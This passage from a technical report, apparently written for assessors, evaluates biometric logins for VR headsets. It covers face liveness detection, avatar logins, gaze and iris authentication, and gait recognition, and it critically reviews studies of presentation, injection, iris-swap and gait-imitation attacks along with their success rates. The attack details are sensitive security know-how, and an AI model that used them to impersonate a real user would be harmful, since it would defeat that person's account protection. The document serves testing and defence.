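| Check | Phone or webcam, headset off | Cameras inside the headset | Service that sees only an avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Whole face available, if the device has a depth sensor | No whole-face shape, at best the relief around the eyes or mouth | None, because software generates the shape |
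| Infrared | Available with an infrared camera | Available, since the cameras already use infrared light | None |
| Blinking and pupil response | Blinks easy to see, pupils harder | Close view of both | Only what the avatar reproduces |
| Expression on request | Available | Available where the headset tracks the face | Suggests that someone is driving the avatar, not who |

An app that receives only the 63 expression values can't use the infrared check either, because those values don't distinguish skin from silicone. The headset's maker has the raw images, so it is in a much better position than an app developer to build a detector.

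### How good face detectors are on phones

The US Department of Homeland Security has run two large tests of commercial face presentation attack detection (PAD), neither of which involved headsets. The first test covered 21 systems, using 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active systems, which ask the user to do something, and two passive ones, which judge an ordinary picture or video, stopped every attack. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the median system missed 2% of prints and screens, but one missed 88%.

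The second test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, used only consumer smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. In results reported in 2026, eight of 12 passive systems rejected few enough genuine users to meet the department's limit, but only one of those eight also met the limit for missed attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six active systems met the limit for missed attacks, and one of these missed none but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

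A detector that does well in one test can do worse when the camera or lighting changes. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 volunteers with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive detectors. The vendors had set their detectors to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office light, seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on all three phones. Four did so when an app took the picture without staff to help, and only one did in dim light.

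One detector rejected nobody in office light on any phone. In dim light it rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. Another detector had its worst dim-light result on the Galaxy, so an assessor can't simply apply a correction for each camera. Howard and colleagues presented no fakes, so their figures cover only false alarms. The department's earlier test did include attacks, and the rates of missed fakes and rejected users both differed markedly between phones.

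*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) describes detectors that do well on the data they were trained on but degrade significantly with new types of attack, cameras or surroundings. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports that compact networks, which a headset could easily run, often learn the conditions of capture along with the signs of a fake. It also cites a comparison in which large general-purpose image networks performed better when the dataset changed. New mask materials also continue to appear. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) provides a dataset of nylon masks for testing how detectors handle unfamiliar fakes.

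Viewing the face from inside a headset changes the distance, the angle, the lighting and how much of the face is visible, all at once. No phone evaluation includes a change that large.

### Remote services and avatars

A remote service needs an external camera to see the wearer's face. If the headset stays on, software must either work with the lower face or edit the headset out of the image. *Headset* (2024), a dataset of people filmed with and without an HTC Vive Pro Eye, lets researchers check whether a person's identity survives such editing. If login software fills in the hidden upper face from stored pictures of the account's owner, it may give the owner's eyes and forehead to whoever is wearing the headset. Tests on photographs with a headset-shaped patch drawn over them are weak evidence for or against this risk. *EmojiHeroVR* (2024) notes that in expression recognition, promising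 results on artificially covered faces still need checking on people wearing real headsets.

An attacker can get generated video to the service by holding a screen up to a camera or by injecting the video through software that poses as a camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) treats liveness detection and detection of such software as complementary layers of defence. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) include deepfake video among the presentation attacks at both levels.

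Norman and Farid (2025), in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, define an avatar deepfake as a single image of one person that moves with another person's head movements and expressions. A legitimate photorealistic avatar works similarly, but the face and the movements belong to the same person. A detector that flags generated faces would therefore flag every legitimate user, and a face matcher would accept anyone controlling that user's avatar.

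*Universal Facial Encoding of Codec Avatars from VR Headsets* (2024) presents a method for driving lifelike avatars from headset cameras. It acknowledges that someone with physical access to a headset could drive its owner's avatar, and recommends a PIN or biometric login. Neither helps if the owner willingly lets a friend use the avatar to sit an exam or a job interview. For that case, the paper suggests checking that the person seen by the headset's inward-facing cameras matches the avatar they are driving.

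A service that receives only the finished avatar has to identify the user by movement. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) describes earlier work on video, called avatar fingerprinting, which assumes the face is synthetic and checks whether its rightful owner is driving it, using mannerisms of speech and expression. *Unveil the Mask* (2026) sets a harder task, in which the system must recognise the driver whatever avatar they use. The avatar's appearance can interfere with this, because a network can score well in training by learning which avatar goes with which person. People also move differently when they talk and when they listen, so a template recorded during one activity may not work for the other.

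These methods rightly test whether someone other than the owner is controlling the avatar, but they don't test whether that person has practised the owner's mannerisms or is replaying the owner's recorded expressions. No public spoofing test appears to exist for a headset login that accepts an avatar's movements as proof of identity.

### When a face result from another device counts

A test result from a phone counts as evidence when the same phone model, with the same software versions, performs face recognition in the finished login. For example, the test laboratory iBeta's *idwall PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2024) names version 1.50 of one application on a Galaxy S22 with Android 12 and an iPhone 12 with iOS 17.1.1. Given Howard and colleagues' results, an assessor should ask for at least a short retest if the product runs on another phone model. FIDO certifies on-device login and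 remote face verification under separate programmes, so the assessor should also check which programme a certificate belongs to.

A detector's failures on a phone are better evidence of how it will perform on a headset than its successes. If it misses a mask with the whole face in view, there is little reason to trust the same software with only a fraction of the face. Success on a phone may not carry over, because the detector may have relied on the forehead or the mask's edge around the jaw, which the headset's cameras can't see.

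If the headset's own cameras supply the sample, the test must be repeated on the headset, even if the maker has licensed a well-tested phone detector. Participants should refit the headset between attempts, as in an iris test, and return on another day. The fakes need to cover the part of the face the cameras see, and patterns calculated to mislead the classifier need a separate test. For an expression login, the attackers should include people who have watched the user's avatar, and the assessor should ask what stops an app from supplying recorded expression values.

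An avatar login needs two further trials, one in which another person controls the user's avatar and one in which the user controls someone else's. A system that accepts the first and rejects the second is recognising the avatar rather than the person controlling it.

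## Eye movements as a login and as a liveness check

A headset that tracks gaze measures the direction of the wearer's eyes many times a second. A login can use this signal to recognise the wearer by how their eyes move, without needing a clear picture of the iris. It can also use the signal to check that the eye is alive, while iris recognition decides whose eye it is. Success at checking that an eye is alive is not evidence that the login can recognise the wearer, because a stranger's eyes are also alive and move naturally.

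### What an eye tracker measures

When people look around, their eyes pause on one spot, usually for a fraction of a second, and then jump very quickly to the next. The pause is called a fixation and the jump is called a saccade. When people follow a moving object, their eyes make a slower, continuous movement called smooth pursuit. Even during a fixation, the eye makes slight drifts and twitches that people have little conscious control over.

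Recognition software usually uses gaze velocity, which is the speed and direction in which the gaze moves. If a tracker takes 72 samples a second and the gaze turns by 2 degrees between consecutive samples, the velocity is 2 × 72, or 144 degrees per second. People differ in how quickly their eyes jump to a target, how accurately they land on it and how steadily they stay there.

The tracker also has to allow for differences in eye anatomy. From the camera images, it can estimate the optical axis, a line through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil. But people look along a different line, the visual axis, because the fovea, the small part of the retina that sees most sharply, lies slightly off the optical axis. The angle between the two lines varies from person to person. Nourmohammadi Khiarak (2021) explains in *Presentation Attack Detection Methods based on Gaze Tracking and Pupil Dynamic*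 that a system can measure this angle by asking the person to look at known points, and then store the correction. This procedure, called calibration, has a large effect on gaze logins.

### Recognising people by their gaze

The largest tests use GazePro, an internal Meta dataset of 9,202 people, each recorded in one session of about 20 minutes in a virtual reality headset with eye tracking about as good as the Meta Quest Pro's. In the 2024 baseline study, Lohr and colleagues used recordings of people watching a dot that jumped around the display. Their best system rejected 2.4% of genuine users at a false match rate of 1 in 50,000 when it had 20 seconds of gaze for enrolment and another 20 for login, and 32.8% when it had five seconds for each.

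Following an earlier edition of FIDO's requirements, the team aimed for at most 3% false rejections at that false match rate, in no more than 30 seconds. The best system met this target but required users to watch a dot for 20 seconds, which is a long time to wait for a headset to unlock.

| Gaze data given to the network (20 seconds) | Genuine users rejected at a false match rate of 1 in 50,000 |
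|---|---|
| One eye, calibrated | 99.2% |
| Both eyes, calibrated | 93.1% |
| Both eyes, only the difference between calibrated and uncalibrated gaze | 45.6% |
| Both eyes, calibrated and uncalibrated gaze | 17.7% |
| The same, with longer training and four networks combined | 2.4% |

The third row suggests that the system may have relied more on the anatomy captured by the calibration than on how a person moves their eyes. The difference between calibrated and uncalibrated gaze mainly reflects the calibration, and the network identified people much better from this difference than from calibrated gaze. Even with longer training, a network given only calibrated gaze from both eyes rejected 76.7% of genuine users.

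The 2.4% figure is hard to apply to a real login because Lohr and colleagues applied one set of calibration values per person to both the enrolment and the login recording. Some of the identifying information was therefore identical in both samples. A user who puts the headset on the next day and recalibrates it will get slightly different values.

Lohr, Proulx and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze Authentication*, tested what happens when login uses a different calibration from enrolment. They used 8,849 people from the same dataset, with two calibrations for each person, one with targets 2 metres away and one with targets 75 centimetres away. When enrolment and login used the same calibration, the best system rejected 0.87% of genuine users at a false match rate of 1 in 50,000. When login used the other calibration, it rejected 99.54%. Systems that used only uncalibrated gaze were unaffected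 by the change, but they rejected at least 87% of genuine users.

Changing the distance is a severe test, and two calibrations at the same distance would probably agree better. The 0.87% figure is just as extreme in the other direction, because it applies only if a user who takes off the headset and recalibrates it gets an identical result. A real product's performance probably lies between the two figures, but they span almost the whole possible range.

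The 2025 study also found that a newer version of the eye-tracking software gave more accurate and steadier gaze estimates but raised the login's false rejections from 0.87% to 10.42% in the best configuration. The team suspects that the newer software conveys the angle between the two axes less reliably. An assessor should repeat the tests after an update to the eye-tracking software, even if the login software hasn't changed.

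### A stranger who inherits the owner's calibration

In the main experiments of both studies, the software processed each stranger's gaze with that stranger's own calibration. But someone who picks up another person's headset may not have calibrated it for their own eyes. If the headset applies the owner's stored calibration, the stranger's signal contains some of the information the login uses to recognise the owner.

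The 2025 study includes a small pilot of this situation with 250 people. The equal error rate was 12.16% in one configuration, compared with 0.17% in the main experiment, and 23.70% in another, compared with 0.18%. At an equal error rate of about 12%, the login accepts roughly one stranger in eight and rejects its owner equally often.

The comparison isn't exact, because the lower rates come from a much larger test. To accept strangers in only 1 in 50,000 attempts, both configurations would have had to reject the owner in more than 98% of logins. That estimate is shaky, because a group of 250 people provides at most 62,250 comparisons between different people, so a rate of 1 in 50,000 amounts to about one false match. The equal error rates are more reliable, and they are poor even though these strangers weren't imitating anyone or using any equipment.

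An assessor should therefore find out which calibration the headset uses before it identifies the wearer. If it uses the owner's calibration, tests with ordinary strangers must use it too. A maker could avoid the problem by requiring a new calibration before every login, but this would take extra time and expose the owner to the calibration changes described above.

### Adding pictures of the eye region

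The eye-tracking cameras also photograph the area around the eye (the periocular region), so a login can combine gaze with appearance without extra hardware. Lohr, Proulx and colleagues (2025), in *Ocular Authentication*, did this with GazePro, using uncalibrated gaze. At a false match rate of 1 in 50,000, a login using only 20 seconds of gaze rejected 87.73% of genuine users, while one using only five pictures of each eye rejected 1.11%. Combining the two scores in a weighted average reduced this to 0.55%, and combining them with a small trained network reduced it to 0.22%.

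Gaze seems to explain only part of the 0.22% result. Five seconds of gaze data, used alone, rejected 98.24% of genuine users. Combining it with one picture of each eye by weighted average rejected 1.93%, hardly better than the 2% for the pictures alone. The trained combination rejected 0.4% with the same weak gaze data, so much of its advantage probably came from the extra training. The team trained it on half of the test group and measured it on the other 953 people, but also used those 953 to choose the best stage of training. The 0.22% is therefore likely to be a little optimistic, and it corresponds to only about two rejected people.

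Combining gaze with images of the eye region makes the login far more practical than gaze alone and removes the dependence on calibration. But most of the accuracy comes from the images, so the combined system may share their weakness to fakes. In a weighted average, a very good match on appearance can compensate for a poor match on movement. The study does not cover spoofing. A tester would need to present a fake that reproduces the owner's eye region and check whether the wrong gaze signal is enough for the system to reject it.

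### Whether anyone has tried to fool a gaze login

All three GazePro studies describe eye movements as resistant to spoofing, but none tested this against an imitator, a replay or a fake. Much of the work they cite for this resistance is about liveness checks, including experiments in which eye movements exposed a printed iris and others on mechanical replicas of the eye. Those experiments support using gaze as a liveness check, but they don't show that a gaze login would reject a person trying to pass as the owner.

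Eye movements should be hard to imitate. A virtual reality headset hides the owner's eyes, and nobody can deliberately copy the exact speed of another person's saccades. If the login shows a moving dot, everyone looks at the same places, so an attacker learns little by knowing where the owner looked. These arguments are plausible, but the spoof acceptance rate still has to be measured.

Replay is a more serious concern, because gaze recordings contain the trait itself. Large research collections already exist. *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality* (2025) describes GazeBaseVR, which holds 5,020 recordings of 407 college-aged people, collected over 26 months at 250 samples a second. In *Through the looking glass*, Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis (2026) extracted fixation, saccade and velocity features from this dataset to study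 how far eye tracking can reveal who an XR user is. Their subject is privacy, but an attacker who can feed recordings into a login could also use one that identifies someone.

GazeBaseVR is also useful to testers because they can compare recordings made months apart. Testers cannot use GazePro to check whether a login still works after such a gap. Lohr and colleagues cite earlier research in which gaze patterns remained recognisable for up to three years, but they expect their own error rates to rise with time since enrolment.

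*Biometric Identification and Presentation-Attack Detection using Micro- and Macro-Movements of the Eyes*, by Makowski, Jäger and colleagues, is the clearest work on replay. It presents a neural network that identifies people from the saccades and tiny involuntary movements of both eyes. To detect a replay, the network also receives a description of what the display showed and checks whether the eyes were responding to it. According to the 2024 study by Lohr and colleagues, a 2021 follow-up by the same group tested 25 people and could reach a decision from as little as one second of data. The follow-up used a laboratory-grade eye tracker, and there appears to be no equivalent test on a consumer headset.

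### Why a printed iris disturbs the gaze signal

Many eye trackers work out gaze from the camera image of the pupil and of a light source's reflection on the cornea, the clear curved surface at the front of the eye. When a real eye turns, the pupil and the reflection shift relative to each other in a predictable way. A printed iris placed in front of the eye is flat, doesn't turn with the eyeball and reflects light differently from a wet cornea. The tracker may still report a gaze direction, but the values jump or wander in ways that a living eye's would not.

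In *Iris Print Attack Detection using Eye Movement Signals*, Raju, Lohr and Komogortsev (2022) trained a neural network to recognise these disturbances, and it outperformed the previous best method. Narkar and David-John (2024) report in *Swap It Like Its Hot* that the network was 98% accurate at detecting printed irises worn as eye patches. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so this figure alone doesn't show how many prints the network accepted or how many genuine users it would have rejected.

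The recording conditions were also much better than in a headset. The network used data from a desktop eye tracker that took 1,000 samples a second while people looked at one fixed point. At that rate, a 1.5-second recording contains 1,500 samples, compared with 108 at GazePro's 72 samples a second. A published dataset of print attacks from Texas State University, where members of the team worked, was recorded with the same kind of equipment and task, and a chin rest kept each person's head still.

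The method of estimating gaze may matter even more than the sampling rate. The headset in the GazePro studies used a neural network that estimates gaze from the appearance of the whole eye, and it returned a gaze direction even when the eye was completely closed. Such a tracker might return smooth, plausible values for a print, where a conventional tracker would produce obvious errors. Headset makers therefore need to test whether prints disturb their own gaze signal.

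Nourmohammadi Khiarak describes an earlier experiment with 100 people in which the attacker presented a print to the eye tracker. The equal error rate was 6.6% when the print was in place during both calibration and recording, and 5.9% when a living eye had already calibrated the tracker, so detection worked about equally well in both cases. This is encouraging for headsets, where an attacker is likely to find the owner's calibration already stored.

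### Challenge and response

A living eye that stares at a fixed point produces a similar signal each time, so a good recording of it might pass a simple liveness check. Challenge and response prevents this by asking for a movement that nobody could have recorded in advance:

1. After the login starts, the headset chooses a random sequence of target positions.
2. It displays the targets one at a time.
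3. The eye tracker records where the wearer looks and when.
4. The software checks that the gaze went to the right places in the right order, with a natural delay.
5. It never uses the same sequence as a challenge again.

Suppose a headset shows five dots, each placed at random in one of nine positions. A recording made for another random sequence would match all five with a probability of (1/9)⁵, or 1 in 59,049. Users blink and look away, so a maker might allow one wrong response. That would make a successful replay 41 times as likely, raising the probability to about 1 in 1,440.

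People usually take around a fifth of a second to begin a saccade towards a new target. If the gaze reaches a dot's position before the dot appears, or always moves after exactly the same delay, it probably isn't a natural response. Looking at a dot that suddenly appears is also close to a reflex, so the user has nothing to memorise.

Nourmohammadi Khiarak describes IriTrack, a related system for ordinary screens in which the user's eyes follow a randomly drawn line. Its developers collected 720 genuine attempts from 18 people. Processing took 3.8 seconds on a PC. On a small screen, the eyes turned too little for the camera to track them well. A headset display covers much more of the field of view, so its targets can be further apart. The trackers in the 2025 calibration study had a median error of about one degree, small enough to distinguish dots ten degrees apart.

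The headset can also brighten the display in a random pattern as a challenge, while the cameras measure how the pupil contracts and widens. This requires no effort from the user, and a print or a rigid artificial eye can't react. In a 2015 experiment that Nourmohammadi Khiarak describes, the researcher compared the pupils' reactions to a flash of light with their spontaneous changes in size, which stood in for eyes that failed to respond. The experiment supports the idea, but it didn't test prints or contact lenses. It had only 26 participants, and none was under stress or had taken anything that affects the pupils. A product would have to work for people who are anxious, tired or taking medication.

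Both kinds of challenge can expose a signal that doesn't respond, but they have much less to detect when the attacker's own living eye responds. Someone wearing a patterned contact lens can still follow dots, and their pupil still reacts behind the lens. Nourmohammadi Khiarak found no published research on contact lenses as an attack on pupil checks.

### Altered images of a living eye

Narkar and David-John tested a more difficult case, in which the attacker performed the gaze task with their own eyes while software altered the camera images to show the victim's iris. An unpredictable challenge doesn't protect against this attack by itself, because the gaze signal comes from a living person responding to the targets in real time rather than from a recording.

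This is an injection attack, although the paper calls it a presentation attack. It assumes that the attacker has an image of the victim's iris and can alter the camera images before they reach the login software. The experiment also assumes that the liveness check uses only the gaze estimates and that no other software checks the images for tampering. A headset that protects the path from camera to matcher may stop the attack before it reaches the liveness check.

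The researchers tested the attack on existing recordings of 13 people and live with 18 people, whose images the software altered as they looked at the targets. They used head-worn eye trackers and a computer monitor, and did not test a complete headset login.

| Measure | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers whom the liveness model took for genuine, on average | 59% (58% in the paper's abstract) | 55% |
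| People in each liveness test | 6 | 7 |
| Attackers whose altered images matched the victim's iris | 10 of 13 (77%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |

An attacker has to pass both checks, which is also how the paper defines success. But the paper reports the two results separately and doesn't give the share of attackers who passed both. Its headline rate of 58% is therefore a failure rate for the liveness model alone, not a spoof acceptance rate for a login.

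If passing one check had no effect on the chance of passing the other, the separate figures suggest that about 45% of attackers would pass both checks offline and 40% online. If the checks were related, the share could be anywhere from 36% to 59% offline and from 27% to 55% online. Even the lowest of these, 27%, is above the overall limits of 20% and 7% for Android's two stronger classes, though it is just within the 30% limit for the weakest class.

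The small samples make all these figures uncertain. The researchers repeated each liveness test with ten random divisions of the participants into training and test groups. This shows how much the result depends on the division, but it doesn't add new people. The iris results are also limited because each condition had only one victim, and another person's iris might have been easier or harder to match.

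The iris matcher was also fairly permissive. It counted two binary templates as a match if the distance between them was below 0.37, while templates from unrelated eyes are normally about 0.5 apart. The altered images had an average distance of 0.36 offline and 0.39 online, so many were close to the limit. A stricter threshold would probably have stopped some of them, but would also have rejected more genuine users.

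The liveness model had little information to work with. The alteration slowed the online system to as few as three images a second, so the researchers reduced all the gaze data to that rate. Most saccades last less than a tenth of a second, so samples a third of a second apart could show that the gaze had moved but not how. The model accepted slightly more than half of the attacks, and random guessing would have accepted half. The reported measures do not include how often it rejected genuine users.

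The result therefore doesn't show how well a detector would work at a headset's usual rate. GazePro's 72 samples a second would provide 24 times as much data, including the speed of each saccade. The drop in image rate is itself suspicious. Online, the alteration reduced the rate by a factor of about nine on average, which a login system could detect without analysing eye movements. But the researchers expect that more efficient software would disturb the signal less and make the attack succeed more often, so a maker shouldn't rely on the slowdown as its only defence.

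The experiment shows that images can combine natural eye movement from one person with the right iris pattern from another. Some altered images had stray white pixels and differences in brightness, and the researchers suggest training a detector to find such traces. They also propose adding digital watermarks to the camera's output and comparing the region around the eye, which would still be the attacker's.

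### How well altered irises fool a matcher

In the master's thesis *Biometric Leakage from Generative Models and Adversarial Iris Swapping for Spoofing Eye-based Authentication*, Michalak (2025) examined a newer way of producing altered eye images. Michalak reports that an iris matcher accepted the images at rates of 100% within similar datasets and up to 70% across datasets. The tests were offline and included no liveness check, so they can't show whether the images would preserve a convincing gaze signal.

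The 100% comes from tests on the same kind of data, against a matcher that had guided the development of the altered images. This is the most favourable case for an attacker, because it assumes access to the matcher. Michalak then trained a matcher on two datasets together, and the results varied more.

| Test images | Matcher | Average share of victims impersonated |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional iris camera, 197 people | Had guided the development of the altered images | 62.2% |
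| Headset, dataset used in development, 31 people | The same | 92.5% |
| Headset, new dataset, 107 people | The same | 39.7% |
| Conventional iris camera, 197 people | Conventional binary-template matcher, not used in development | 11.0% |

*None of the people in these tests had been in the training data.*

The "up to 70%" refers to the most successful attacker in the third row. The least successful attacker impersonated fewer than 5% of the victims, and the average was 39.7%. The maximum is relevant because an attacker may well choose the best combination of eyes, but a typical attempt would be less successful.

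The matcher was also weak without any attack. Its equal error rate was 8.47% on the new headset dataset and 13.74% on the other headset dataset. At the threshold for the lower rate, about one stranger in twelve would match by accident. A commercial login with a false match rate of 1 in 50,000 would use a much stricter threshold, and the thesis doesn't show how many altered images would pass it.

The last row is somewhat reassuring, because images developed against one matcher usually failed against a different one. However, the 11% success rate is still above the 7% that Android permits for its strongest class, and the test used pictures from a conventional camera. On one of the headset datasets, the binary-template matcher had an equal error rate of 26.88% without any attack, so it would have given a headset little protection. Mi and colleagues found a similar decline in accuracy when they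 applied an older method to headset images.

In the thesis, Michalak also adapted an image generator to the irises of 100 people, and it sometimes produced pictures that a matcher accepted as those people's eyes. Michalak warns that a company sharing such a generator may be giving away its users' iris patterns, even if it never releases the photographs used to train it.

### Using a gaze check in an iris login

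Passing a gaze check shows that the tracker received a signal like that of a living eye following the target. It cannot show whose eye produced the signal, whether the iris pattern in the images belongs to that eye, or whether the user was coerced.

The check is still worth having because it makes prints and old recordings much harder to use, and those attacks require less access to the headset than altering its camera images. The login should take its iris images from the same frames it uses to track gaze. If it matches the iris first and checks for liveness a few seconds later, an attacker could use a fake for the first step and their own eye for the second.

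A test should therefore run the matcher and the gaze check together and count the attempts that pass both. It needs at least three kinds of attempt: a static instrument such as a print, a recording of an earlier login, and a living eye with a false pattern over the iris. If an attacker could plausibly gain control of the software, the test also needs altered camera images. The tester should also record the results of each check separately, because a weak gaze check could go unnoticed if the matcher happened to reject the fakes.

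The choice of bona fide participants matters just as much. Some people have nystagmus, which makes the eyes move involuntarily, and others have eyes that point in different directions or see with only one eye. A detector trained on typical eyes may classify their gaze as abnormal. A maker that leaves these people out of the test will report a lower false alarm rate than its customers experience, and may have to weaken the check after the product is on sale.

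## Testing gait recognition

Anyone in the room can easily watch and film a person's walk, unlike their eye movements inside a headset. The security of a gait login therefore depends on how hard it is for someone else to produce the same signal in the headset's motion sensors. Most experiments on this used phones or other body-worn sensors, so an assessor has to judge which results would hold for a sensor on the head.

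### How steps become a score

With each step, the head rises and falls slightly, and the landing foot sends a small jolt up through the body. The headset's accelerometers record a series of peaks, and its gyroscopes record slight nods and turns. The pattern repeats every two steps, one with each foot, and researchers call this a gait cycle. The signal is clear enough to pick out individual steps, since Tasca and Rosati (2025) detected foot contacts in real-world walking with a single head-worn sensor.

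The head also moves when the wearer looks around, and those movements mix with those caused by walking. Medical researchers have the same difficulty, which *Detection of Gait Events Using Ear-Worn IMUs During Functional Movement Tasks* (2025) examined in 68 people who turned or moved their heads as they walked.

Abdrabou, Sherif and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Based Fraudulent Attempts on Gait Based Profiles*, describe a phone login that shows how a recogniser can work:

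1. The software combines the three directions of acceleration into one overall strength, √(x² + y² + z²). Readings of 6, 2 and 9 give 11, and the result stays the same if the phone rotates in the pocket.
2. It takes a short piece from the middle of the signal, looks for the places where that piece recurs, and uses the spacing to cut the signal into gait cycles.
3. It discards cycles that differ too much from the rest and stores the most typical one as the template.
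4. At login, it compares a new cycle with the template.

The comparison uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of one signal to line it up with another, so a slightly slower step can still match. The software divides the remaining difference by the average difference among the user's enrolment cycles. If the enrolment cycles differ by 40 units on average and the new cycle differs from the template by 50, the ratio is 1.25, which this login accepts because its limit is 1.3.

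Other recognisers cut the signal into windows of fixed length instead of looking for cycles. They calculate statistics for each window, such as the average and the number of peaks, and pass these to a classifier. *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (Kumar, Isik and Mohan, 2023) cites an experiment in which windows gave 92.7% accuracy and cycles 79.1% on the same data, though only 11 people took part. Windows can take longer to fill. Kumar and colleagues used eight-second windows, which cover about 16 steps at a normal pace.

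### GaitLock and later work on headsets

The best-known gait login for a head-worn device is *GaitLock*. Shen, Wen and colleagues (2018) built it for Google Glass, light smart glasses with a small display, and it uses only the glasses' own motion sensors. Its recogniser combines dynamic time warping with a sparse representation classifier, which looks for a few stored samples that together reproduce the new one and then checks whose samples they are. The recogniser ran on the glasses themselves and used little energy.

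GaitLock recognised people with more than 98% success from five steps. According to Giaretta, it combines accelerometer and gyroscope data and still reached 95% with five steps of uncontrolled outdoor walking, about 20% better than the best alternative. Five steps take two or three seconds, which is quick enough for a login. But both figures measure how accurately GaitLock recognises people, not how often someone imitating the user's walk would get in.

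The results may not hold for an enclosed headset either, because Google Glass leaves the wearer's view of the floor almost clear and adds little weight to the head. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Influence of Embodied Avatars on Gait Parameters*, found that people walk differently in virtual and real environments. The avatar's appearance could also affect their walk, and after using an elderly avatar, participants walked differently in the real world too. A user who enrols before starting a game and logs in again halfway through it may therefore walk rather differently the second time.

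Later work on gait login for headsets seems sparse. *Continual Learning on Gait Recognition*, a master's thesis (Owusu, 2023), uses smart glasses and deep learning to identify people by their walk. Other researchers have used signals that don't require walking. *VibHead* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a headset login based on vibration, and *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes SkullID, which measures how sound changes as it travels through the skull.

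*PassWalk* uses footsteps and gaze to enter a secret graphical password, which is easy to mistake for gait recognition. In a test with 15 users and seven attackers, 1.1% of attacks by observation succeeded, compared with 21.5% against a password typed on a virtual keyboard. These results indicate how well the password stays hidden, but not whether one person can imitate another's walk.

### People imitating a walk they had watched

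Abdrabou and colleagues enrolled 30 people aged 19 to 25, each with a phone in the right trouser pocket. They recruited 15 others as attackers and matched each to a user of similar height and build. The attackers studied videos of that user from three angles for as long as they liked, and had three attempts each. The login accepted 37.8% of the attackers' attempts and rejected the real users 22.3% of the time.

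The 37.8% fits 17 of 45 attempts, although the paper at one point describes it as a share of attackers, which isn't possible with 15 people. If 17 attempts succeeded, at least six attackers, and possibly all 15, got in within their three attempts. The paper gives no acceptance rate for strangers who walked normally, so the effect of the imitation is unclear. The attackers' similar build or a lenient threshold may explain part of the result.

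Earlier experiments, most of which Kumar and colleagues review, reached different conclusions about whether anyone can learn another person's walk. Stang concluded in a 2007 thesis, *Gait analysis*, that it was rather easy. Mjaaland and colleagues later trained imitators for up to six weeks and concluded that it was difficult. Muaaz and Mayrhofer hired mime artists, who failed to imitate other people's walks. In an earlier experiment that Kumar also worked on, an imitator trained on a treadmill and had more success.

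| Experiment | Imitators and targets | Help the imitators had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stang | 13 imitators, five recorded walks | Live graphs of their own signal and a score, 15 attempts at each walk | Some exceeded a 50% match |
| Mjaaland and colleagues, short test | Six imitators, one target | Feedback between sessions | None got in |
| Mjaaland and colleagues, long test | One imitator | Six weeks of training | Too little data for a firm conclusion |
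| Muaaz and Mayrhofer | Five mime artists, four targets | Ten minutes of rehearsal, then live feedback | Best match 25%, with 50% needed |
| Kumar's treadmill experiment | One imitator, 18 targets | A treadmill and feedback on the signal | Average false acceptance rate rose from 4% to 26% |
| Abdrabou and colleagues | 15 imitators of similar build to their targets | Videos from three angles | 37.8% of attempts accepted |

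Stang's result is weaker than it sounds, because all five walks came from one person and success meant a high correlation between two graphs, which is a looser test than getting past a login. The mime artists' failure offers only limited reassurance, since a walk can look right to an audience and still produce the wrong accelerations. Muaaz and Mayrhofer's system discarded 27% of the imitation attempts as too irregular, and the artists' steps became more irregular the more they tried. Mjaaland and colleagues similarly found that too much training made people walk mechanically, and also that statistics about the signal helped imitators more than video did.

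The treadmill experiment is the most worrying for login security, because training one person raised the average false acceptance rate across 18 users more than sixfold. A test in which imitators only watch a video may therefore underestimate what a patient attacker could achieve.

### Matching against a collection of other people's walks

An attacker can use someone who already walks like the user instead of learning the user's walk. Kumar and colleagues tested this with a "dictionary" of recorded walks, named after attacks that try lists of common passwords. It held 178 walks from nine people of varied age and build, who walked in different styles. The targets were 55 people who had walked normally along a corridor in two sessions, with a phone in the right trouser pocket.

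The researchers assumed that the attacker has the device, a sample of the user's walk from a data breach or a deceptive app, and the help of the person whose recorded walk is most like the user's. The attacker doesn't need to know how the recogniser works.

The researchers tested every recorded walk against every user's classifier, using five types of classifier and all 15 combinations of four phone sensors. The average false acceptance rate was 6% for ordinary strangers and 59% for the walk that worked best against each user. Even the most resistant type of classifier accepted 53% of these best attacks on average. Elsewhere, the paper gives the increased rate as 32–40%, but those figures match its averages of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, which understate the attack's success.

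Vulnerability varied widely between users. With the most resistant type of classifier and only the accelerometer, no walk in the collection raised the false acceptance rate for 11 of the 55 users. With all four sensors, the number of unaffected users rose to 18, but the other 37 had false acceptance rates of at least 50%.

The rise from 6% to 59% overstates what the deliberately varied walks contributed. The 6% is an average over all the strangers, while the 59% is for only the best of 178 walks, chosen after the researchers had seen all the results. The classifiers had also trained on samples from the strangers but not from the nine imitators. The best of 178 ordinary walks by people the classifiers had not trained on might also have done far better than 6%. If so, a large collection of ordinary recordings would already be dangerous.

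The researchers also tested the classifiers only on recorded walks, so nobody had to repeat the right walk to unlock a phone. Two recordings in the same style resembled each other much more than recordings in different styles, so a repeat might well work, but the 59% is not a measured spoof acceptance rate (SAR). A limit on failed attempts would stop an attacker from trying the whole collection on a locked device, but an attacker with a sample of the user's walk could choose the closest match beforehand.

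Imitators who resembled the target in age, build or gender had no clear advantage. Pairing attackers with users by height and build, as Abdrabou and colleagues did, may therefore miss the person in the group most likely to fool the system. A tester can find better attackers by comparing recorded gait signals.

### From the pocket to the head

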